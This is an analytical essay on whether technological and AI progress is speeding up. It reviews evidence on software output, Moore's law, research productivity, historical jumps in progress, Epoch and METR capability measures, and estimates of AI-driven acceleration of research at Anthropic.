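The survey also gives a small shop the same weight as a large company, and an owner may not know what employees do with their own accounts. This helps explain why so many more workers than firms report using AI. The difference also matters for productivity, because employees can finish memos sooner without the business reorganising its work, much as factories installed a single large motor without reorganising theirs.

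### More code, but few more finished programs

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed public records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

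The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

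Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages where people still review, combine and publish the code, which is an example of the bottleneck theory within a single industry. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, lower than growth models with AI usually assume, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

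The number of new applications in four large marketplaces has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and more of them fail to attract even a modest number of users. The data do not show whether the additional applications are poor or people need time to discover them.

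The study omits software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie. People who adopt a new tool may also be about to start a busy period anyway, though the matching and several other checks reduce that risk. A 30 per cent rise in releases is small compared with the growth in code, but it would be impressive in most industries.

Other counts give smaller effects. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the data behind a study of 30 million commits, estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), an analysis by the research company Answer.AI, found that software packages created after ChatGPT's release had 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014. But the figure had already reached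 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, and automatic publishing tools may explain the rise just as well.

### Is social change accelerating?

Toffler cared less about output than about how quickly people's lives changed. A study in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* examined this for the United States, using about a century of data on population, health, home life and education, religion, work, wealth, and law and order. It responded to a claim, published in the same journal a decade earlier, that social change had reached "hyper-speed" and was outpacing technology.

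Nearly all the indicators changed faster in the first half of the century than in the second. The only one that had sped up sharply since the 1970s was the share of Americans in prison. The researchers found no sign of regular long waves, and thought the record looked more like long stable periods broken by short bursts of rapid change.

Some of the slowdown was unavoidable. Once most children finish school or most homes have running water, those shares cannot keep rising quickly. Indicators that go back a century also leave out anything nobody measured in 1920, such as screen time. The study therefore cannot show that life is changing more slowly overall. It does count against the claim that everything is speeding up, because it covers many areas of life and the researchers did not choose the indicators for the shape of their curves.

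### Has faster invention sped up the economy?

By broad measures, technological change has not accelerated so far. US total factor productivity grew faster between 1920 and 1970 than in the decades that followed, even though computers improved enormously in those later decades. New products now reach people sooner, and generative AI has spread about twice as fast as the internet did. But quick adoption has not yet brought a comparable rise in economic output, and even in software, most of the increase in activity does not reach users.

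This is only weak evidence against a later break. The break in the American figures came about half a century after Edison's first power stations, and ChatGPT has been public for only four years. If AI eventually raised the yearly addition to TFP as much as the break of the 1930s did, TFP growth would rise from a little under 1 per cent a year to nearly 3 per cent. Since the war, yearly growth has typically differed from its average by about 1.5 percentage points, so a five-year average is uncertain by about 0.7 points. A jump of 2 points should become visible within about five years of its start.

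## Performance records of single technologies

A performance record tracks what a single technology can do or what it costs, whereas productivity figures average over everything an economy produces. Researchers pick a unit that keeps its meaning over the decades, such as calculations per second or dollars per watt of solar power. They correct prices for inflation and usually keep only the points that beat all earlier ones. This selection makes old records easier to assemble, because a historian has to find the best calculating machine of 1930 but not the hundreds of others. But the resulting series shows the best technology available at each date rather than what was typically in use.

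### Moore's law

The best-known record is the number of components on a computer chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild and later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number on the most economical chips had doubled about every year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real data points on Moore's chart: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. Moore extended the trend to predict 65,000 components by 1975.

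In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi retraces how Moore explained the growth in 1975. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and smaller components let engineers fit 32 times as many into the same area. Together, these account for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever circuit design, which brought the total to 64,000. Tuomi points out that no such chip existed, and that the one Moore cited stored 16,384 bits. Moore thought engineers had nearly used up the clever designs, so he forecast a doubling every two years from then on. He therefore expected annual growth to fall from 100 per cent to 41 per cent.

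A doubling every two years is extremely fast, but it is steady, like the growth in Adams's coal figures, so it is not evidence of acceleration. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, claimed that progress "seems to be accelerating", which would mean that doubling times were getting shorter.

### Did chips follow an exponential at all?

Tuomi denied that the number of transistors on chips had grown even at a steady rate. On Intel's microprocessors, it doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chips of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. It then jumped from 7.5 million on the first Celeron chips of 1998 to 42 million on the Pentium 4 of 2000, largely because Intel had moved memory onto the processor chip.

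Over the whole period the irregularities nearly cancel out. The count rose from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings, or one every 24 to 25 months. Moore's two-year rule therefore gives roughly the right total, although actual growth differed greatly from it for years at a time. The popular 18-month version, which Moore never proposed, would have put nearly 1.5 billion transistors on the Pentium 4, far more than the actual 42 million.

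Prices are even harder to interpret. In one set of estimates that Tuomi cites, the price of a desktop computer of given quality fell by 18 per cent a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34 per cent a year in the early 1990s and by 41 per cent a year in the late 1990s, which would be real acceleration. But the economist Ariel Pakes, using another method, put the fall at only 17 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000. The gap between the two estimates for the late 1990s is about as large as the supposed acceleration.

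Kurzweil replied to Tuomi by comparing two computers. At MIT in 1967 he had used a machine that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. He had recently bought one for 2,000 dollars that ran a billion instructions per second. If Tuomi were right, he wrote, these machines "never really existed". If the old machine cost 3 million dollars, computing per dollar had improved about six-million-fold in some 36 years, doubling about every 19 months.

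Two machines can only establish an average growth rate, though, not whether the rate changed between them. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, conclude that Tuomi and Kurzweil meant different things by "exponential". Tuomi used it strictly, for growth at a constant rate, and Kurzweil used it loosely, for very fast growth. Tuomi had not claimed that progress was linear, although Kurzweil accused him of doing so. Tuomi's definition is more useful for judging acceleration, because growth that is exponential in the loose sense can have a rising, falling or constant rate.

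### A test for shrinking doubling times

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, looked directly for acceleration in six data series. The series cover the storage, transmission and processing of information, each measured by raw performance and by performance per dollar. They run from punch cards to optical discs and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers, and five of the six go back to the nineteenth century.

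They fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape parameter. This parameter equals 1 − *r* in the general growth equation, so zero means exponential growth and a negative value means growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. When the parameter is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount each year. With a parameter of −0.05, for example, a doubling time of 5 years in 1900 would shrink to about 1.5 years in 2000 and reach zero in the 2040s.

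The parameter was below zero by a statistically significant amount in all six series, so Nagy and his colleagues rejected a single exponential for each one. This is among the best evidence for acceleration in the history of technology, because the units are meaningful and the series are long.

It does not show what kind of acceleration took place. They also tried Kurzweil's preferred curve, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and a pair of plain exponentials joined at a break. The broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. The dates of the fitted singularities were too uncertain to use. The economist William Nordhaus had found a major break in computing speed around the Second World War, when electronics began to replace gears. A century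 of apparent acceleration could therefore be a single jump from a slow constant growth rate to a fast one, similar to one of Hanson's transitions but on a smaller scale.

Later records favour that reading over the hyperbola. Rieber and Muehlhauser report that processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. The capacity of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, doubled every 18 months for two decades, then every 24 months from 1998, and only once in the 48 months between 2006 and 2010. Hard-drive prices rose for a while after floods hit factories in Thailand in 2011. Growth in computations per dollar held up best, but its rate was steady, with no sign of the ever-shorter doubling times that a hyperbola requires.

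### Progress as a random walk

J. Doyne Farmer, one of Nagy's co-authors, and François Lafond went beyond computing in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They used cost data on 53 technologies and treated each as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average yearly change + random shock

In the model, the shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the model predicts that prices will resume falling from the new, higher level rather than return to the old trend line. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost, not from a line drawn through all the old data.

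Errors come from two sources. Shocks pile up, which adds an error that grows with the square root of the forecast horizon. The forecaster also has to estimate the average change from a limited past, and that mistake grows in proportion to the horizon. With *m* years of past data, the typical error in log cost after *t* years is

size of a yearly shock × √(t + t²/m)

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10 per cent a year over the past 20 years, with typical yearly shocks of 15 per cent. If today's cost is 100, the forecasts are as follows.

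| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 77–105 |
| 5 | 59 | 41–86 |
| 10 | 35 | 20–62 |
| 20 | 12 | 5–31 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from many past dates, each based on a few years of earlier data, and comparing them with what happened. Once they allowed each shock to carry over partly into the following year, the errors, pooled across the technologies, grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the theory predicts.

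The model also implies that apparent acceleration may be due to chance. In the example, chance alone moves the average for any ten-year period by nearly 5 percentage points, so a fall of 8 per cent a year in one decade and 14 per cent in the next would be unremarkable even if the underlying pace had not changed.

Many engineers prefer to link progress to production instead of time. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative output doubles. If that percentage is 20 and output doubles every four years, cost falls by about 5 per cent a year. If output starts doubling every two years, cost falls by about 11 per cent a year. Past trends would then continue at a faster rate simply because more activity would bring faster improvement. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecasts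 only slightly better than a plain time trend, and that the two usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. Past data can barely distinguish them because output has also tended to grow exponentially.

### How unusual computing is

Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee tried to estimate how fast almost every technology improves in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They argue that long-run records follow exponentials with constant yearly rates, and that S-curves appear only over short periods. Long performance records exist for only a few dozen technologies, so they used patents to estimate the other rates. Earlier work had found that a technology improves faster if its patents are central to the network of citations. They divided the American patent system into 1,757 technologies and predicted a rate for each.

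The predicted rates of improvement range from about 2 per cent a year, for mechanical skin treatments such as hair removal, to more than 200 per cent for some kinds of network software. About 80 per cent of the technologies are predicted to improve by less than 25 per cent a year. The predicted rate for integrated circuits is 42 per cent, close to Moore's law, and most of the technologies predicted to improve faster than that depend on software.

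Small differences in these rates compound into large ones. At 42 per cent a year, performance rises about 33-fold in a decade. At 10 per cent it rises 2.6-fold, and at 2 per cent by little more than a fifth. Extrapolating from chips to technology in general therefore treats one of the fastest cases as typical. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because they are predicted from citations rather than measured. The method also assumes a constant rate for each technology, so it cannot show whether technologies are speeding up.

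### More researchers for the same growth

A steady growth rate does not show how much work it takes to sustain it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several fields with the research behind it. They divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, then divided the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

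"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) counts the research of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers to measure the effort behind Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate at the end of the period as at the start. That is a fall of nearly 7 per cent a year, so research productivity halved about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the research would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

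There were about 21.5 doublings in that period, so each one took roughly 14 per cent more research than the last. If the number of researchers stopped growing now and the pattern held, each doubling would take roughly 14 per cent longer than the one before, and the next ten would take about 39 years instead of 20.

Farming shows a similar pattern. American yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady pace, but research on them grew much faster, so research productivity fell by around 5 per cent a year on average. Research effort behind new drugs rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014. Drug approvals per unit of effort fell to an eleventh of their original level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth. For cancer, Bloom and his colleagues found that the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s,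 then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006. Falling research productivity is therefore common, but it is not universal or always permanent.

The main objection, from growth theorists such as Peter Howitt and Alwyn Young, is that an economy with more researchers may also have more kinds of product, so that each product gets no more research than before. Total research would then rise without faster growth, even if ideas for each product were no harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues studied single technologies to meet this objection. With transistors and maize, the extra research went into the same product, and research productivity still fell.

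They may also have picked unusual cases. To check, they compared growth in sales and similar measures with growth in research at thousands of American firms. Research productivity fell in most firms, by roughly 10 per cent a year on average. This evidence covers more cases but is harder to interpret, since a firm's sales can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its inventions.

Another objection is that research productivity falls in these calculations because they measure growth in percentages. Measured in transistors added to a chip, research productivity was more than 100,000 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and his colleagues use percentages because most growth theory treats an idea as a proportional improvement, but Philippon's additive results make that choice less obvious for the economy as a whole. The choice matters less for crops. When a yield doubles at a steady percentage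 rate, the amount added each year also only about doubles, and research on most of these crops grew by far more than that.

Falling research productivity supports the continuation view's explanation of the past, that growth continued because people put ever more effort into research, but it does not rule out a break. Chip performance doubled with each 14 per cent increase in research. In the model with ideas that get harder to find, that is a return to research of about 5, far above the threshold of 1 at which growth would run away if chips could do all the research on better chips. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives a return of only about one-third. The figure for chips is probably too high, because it is calculated from the industry's own research, while the advances came partly from university science, better software and cheaper materials.

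### A search for sudden jumps

Smooth averages could also hide occasional leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) searched history for them. The researchers measured a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivered at once. Suppose a record stands at 600 units after rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old pace. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years large, and one of 10 to 100 years moderate.

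A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of them large. Many appeared in data so sparse or noisy that they might not be real. The researchers judged that ten events had produced a large jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend, and these events affected 12 of the 38 trends.

One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a converted bomber, roughly four times as fast as the record liner. For military cargo, AI Impacts puts this jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of a record liner a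 few years later, but couldn't fly 1,600 miles. Aircraft speed and range both improved step by step, and once aircraft could fly far enough to cross the ocean, years of gains in speed appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. Someone could therefore have predicted the jump by tracking aircraft instead of ships.

Nuclear weapons fit gradual progress less well. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts counts this jump as around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The figure depends on how one extends the old trend, and would be about three million years if explosive power had been rising by a constant amount each year. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump, including a newly discovered source of energy,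 a vast increase in spending, and a chain reaction that works only above a critical mass. The jump was in power per kilogram, but the researchers found no clear improvement in power per dollar.

How far the steamship *Great Eastern* was ahead of trend depends on the growth curve assumed. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship lost money for years. Growth did not continue along the hyperbola, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

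### What the base rate implies

On average, each trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, a given trend would have roughly a 3 per cent chance of one in the next 30 years, and a thousand unrelated trends would together produce about one a year. Jumps in narrow measures are an ordinary part of technological history. They fit the continuation view well enough, since people made all of these inventions and the jumps usually affected one measure but not most others. Jumps also don't seem to have become more common since 1800. Grace counts nine clear events after 1900, including moderate ones, and seven of them happened by 1960.

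AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rate as a loose upper limit. It also found far more jumps in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to overall usefulness. But measuring jumps in years of progress makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. If a technology doubles every two years, 100 years of progress is 50 doublings, or a factor of about a thousand trillion, so no plausible invention in computing could count as a large jump. AI Impacts found no large jump in chess programs or image recognition, but for this reason that is weak evidence that AI cannot make sudden advances that matter.

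Lasting changes of pace may be more relevant to the break view than jumps are. Grace counted a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Book production in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and it began doubling every 43 years soon after the printing press arrived. Some changes didn't last. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

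## Measurements of AI progress since 2023

If AI progress speeds up once and then continues at a constant rate, as book production did after the printing press, the future may still be a faster version of the past. A rate that keeps rising, along with the share of research that AI does, would suggest a break from the past. People disagree about which has happened since 2023, partly because some look only at released models while others have seen figures for unreleased ones.

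### How the Epoch index works

Most AI tests can distinguish better models from worse ones for only a year or two, between the time when models get almost every question wrong and the time when they get almost every question right. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this by linking many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It requires at least four test scores for each model and used more than three dozen tests in 2025.

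Epoch links the tests through models that took more than one. If a model took both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores show how much harder the second is. Epoch can then compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard test. In practice, it estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty at the same time, choosing the values that best fit the actual results.

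The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score is therefore informative only when compared with another. Epoch also recalculates the whole index when it adds models or tests, which can move old scores by a few points.

Like an Elo rating, the index is logarithmic. On any one test, a fixed gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed factor. If 10 points multiply the odds by four on some test, a model that answers 20 per cent of the questions correctly would rise to 50 per cent with 10 more points, 80 per cent with 20 more, and 94 per cent with 30 more. A steady climb on the index therefore means the odds grow exponentially, and progress accelerates only if the yearly gain in points increases.

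### The step in 2024 and the rate since then

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, a rate roughly 90 per cent faster. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40 per cent, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Laboratories were also relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

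The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the index. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain, so the earlier slope of 8 points a year is less reliable than the later one. But other evidence supports the explanation. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year, so reasoning alone could account for the whole acceleration.

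Epoch AI tested four measures of AI ability for acceleration and found a clear speed-up in several of them. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and that it had few suitable tests outside programming and mathematics.

The latest scores are higher than a straight line would predict. The best reasoning model scored 136.6 in September 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The top score rose by about 15 points a year between the first two dates and 19 points a year between the last two. If it had risen by 14 points a year after GPT-5, it would now be about 168 and would take another five or six months to reach 174.

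This is only weak evidence of acceleration, because it depends on one model. Globaia describes the November score as a jump but leaves open whether scores have begun to rise faster. A single score can also be off by several points. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, was 151.5 to 158.4.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI ability in a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how each system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. A system with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, often much faster than the person would.

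In METR's table of January 2026, the doubling time of the horizon depends heavily on the first year included.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 295 hours |

A single exponential would give about the same doubling time from any starting year, so these figures suggest that growth sped up, though they do not show that it kept speeding up. If the pace had changed only once, in 2024, a window starting in 2019 would include the slower years before the change and so give a longer doubling time than a window starting in 2024. The shortest window also contains the fewest models, so one or two strong ones can skew the result.

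In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut removes about a third of a doubling. An 89-day doubling time would become 93 days if measured over two years, which contain about eight doublings, and about 106 days if measured over six months. The correction therefore barely changes the long-run trend, but it makes it unwise to announce a new trend after two or three releases.

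A bigger problem is that the best models are now too capable for the test to measure reliably. Globaia's copy of METR's chart, with data to April 2026, shows a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 and puts the best system at roughly 17 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, nobody can tell where its success rate would fall to half. The chart therefore becomes unreliable in the spring of 2026, just when the argument about a new acceleration starts.

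METR has been looking for replacement measures. In July 2026 it proposed an "expenditure horizon" to measure how well an AI agent can optimise something, and tried it out on training a small language model. In an update on 20 November, METR wrote that the abilities important for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### How a time horizon could become infinite

Even with a perfect set of tasks, the scale would have a problem, because the horizon grows without limit as a system's failure rate approaches zero. Suppose a system has the same chance of ruining a task in every hour's worth of human work. If that chance is 10 per cent, its horizon is 6.6 hours, meaning it has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person that long. The horizon is 69 hours at 1 per cent and 693 hours at 0.1 per cent.

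At that point, Ord explains, the system has only reached 100 per cent reliability on this kind of task. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples, continuing to learn on the job or having original ideas, which the tasks don't test. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Ord adds that the horizon measures a duration, not a speed, so it can rise rapidly without any fall in the time it takes to build the next model. Singular growth would require that time to fall. An upward curve in the horizon on METR's chart would therefore be good evidence that software agents are improving, but poor evidence of runaway growth.

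### How much of the research AI does

To learn whether machines are replacing people as inventors, someone has to look at the work itself, because test scores cannot show it. Anthropic did this in September 2026, in the study behind the chart that Narayanan commented on. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each one every month on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At the "AI leads" level, its model Claude takes a general request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. Globaia gives the share of work at that level.

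| Month of 2026 | March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI leads | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

In August 2025, AI's role in most of the work was limited to assisting. A year later, it was collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of the work, but Anthropic had fully automated none of it. That share has risen fast, but a share cannot grow exponentially for long, and it rose by 9 percentage points in May and only 4 in August.

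Claude made the ratings, and Anthropic checked them against its staff's. Claude and the staff agreed exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 per cent of the time. Two members of staff rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time. The comparison makes Claude look like a good rater, but the disagreement among staff also means that the levels are vague. If people who do the work can't agree where "collaborates" ends and "leads" begins, the figure of 26 per cent could easily have been 15 or 40. Whether the figure is rising or falling is more reliable than its exact value, provided that successive ratings applied the same standard.

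Epoch AI drew up its own list of 62 tasks at frontier laboratories. Its best guess was that AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, producing training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, decide which models to release and divide up the computing power. These decisions are close to what Narayanan calls the work between tasks.

OpenAI made a similar claim about itself in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The trade publication Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

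Staff estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had said about a previous model a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way the company framed them. People are also bad at guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, and finishing certain tasks 12 times as fast does not make the whole company 12 times as fast.

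Code output offers a less subjective clue. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that work other than coding limits how much more code researchers can produce. If they used to spend half their time on that other work, and every piece of code still needs its share of it, even instantaneous coding would only double their code output. A larger increase implies either that AI speeds up the other work too or that people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Demirer and colleagues found a lot of the latter among ordinary programmers, whose code output grew far more than their output of finished software.

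### Did the pace double in 2026?

In September 2026, Naam argued that AI ability had jumped when strong new models arrived ahead of schedule that spring, but that progress had then continued at its old pace. He also saw no upward trend in how well models did on real research tasks at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same month that progress had become "drastically faster" and asked the industry to slow down.

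Anthropic's own estimates were more cautious than its chief executive's. In the public version of an August report, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and gave a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in the documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model. It raised this figure to 1.7 in the documentation for a later model.

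The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then, a ratio of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

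Naam's argument now looks weaker, because METR was able to include models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump at the model Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He says the internal models rule this out. That claim is too strong, because those models cover only a few months, but they do make a change of rate more likely than it seemed in September.

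METR's figure also depends on how it is calculated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that different ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR can explain the lower figure in two ways. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025 and gained some of its speed by catching up, which would make 1.4 more accurate. Alternatively, the rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, which would make 1.4 too low. Public data also give about 1.4 for the field as a whole, because the rate since GPT-5, 19 points a year, is 1.36 times Epoch's trend of 14.

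Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised about its own result. The tests cover work that is easy to check, and the years from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year rather than 15, the same 29 points would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR was careful, but others have to take its finding on trust until they can examine the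 data. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic has sped up on checkable tasks, but the factor of two is much less reliable.

### Three patterns that fit the same year

A faster year could also be followed by quite different futures. Each row in the table starts in October 2025, when Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 points a year, and the last three rows each show a gain of 29 points in the first twelve months.

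| Points gained after | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (15 a year) | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
| One early jump of 14 points, then 15 a year | 21.5 | 29 | 36.5 | 44 |
| A step up to a constant 29 a year | 14.5 | 29 | 43.5 | 58 |
| A rate that rises steadily from 15 | 11 | 29 | 54 | 86 |

The second row represents Naam's view, the third represents the continuation view at a higher speed, and only the fourth suggests a break. Scores from within the year could in principle distinguish the rows, but the last two differ by at most 3.5 points before October 2026, which is about the uncertainty in a single score. By April 2027 they would differ by more than 10 points. METR's calculation fits one slope before October 2025 and another after it, so it measures how much faster progress was in the past year but not whether the rate is still rising. Globaia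 reports that the publication Scheme raised the same objection and estimates that the real speed-up is between 1.2 and 1.5 if one unusually large training run caused the jump.

The longer record gives some support to the fourth row. The rate nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 8 points a year to 15, and may have nearly doubled again eighteen months later. One step fits the continuation view easily, but a series of proportionally equal steps would mean that the rate keeps rising. However, only one company had a second step close to that size, whereas the first occurred across the industry. The rate for public models rose from about 14 points a year to perhaps 19, a proportionally smaller increase than the first.

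### Money, methods and feedback from AI

Even a rising rate could have ordinary causes. Companies might be spending more each year, or researchers might have found a better method, as they did with reasoning models.

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast the main inputs to AI progress grow. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If training compute grew as fast as the stock of chips, the share of progress due to hardware would be about half with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, or about a third with it rising tenfold each year, and better methods would account for the rest.

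But none of this explains an acceleration. Computing power that grows by the same percentage every year produces steady progress on a logarithmic scale like Epoch's. For progress to go twice as fast, computing power would have to grow faster too, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. That does not rule out a role for the computing power used in experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments, so a company could speed up its research without training a disproportionately large model.

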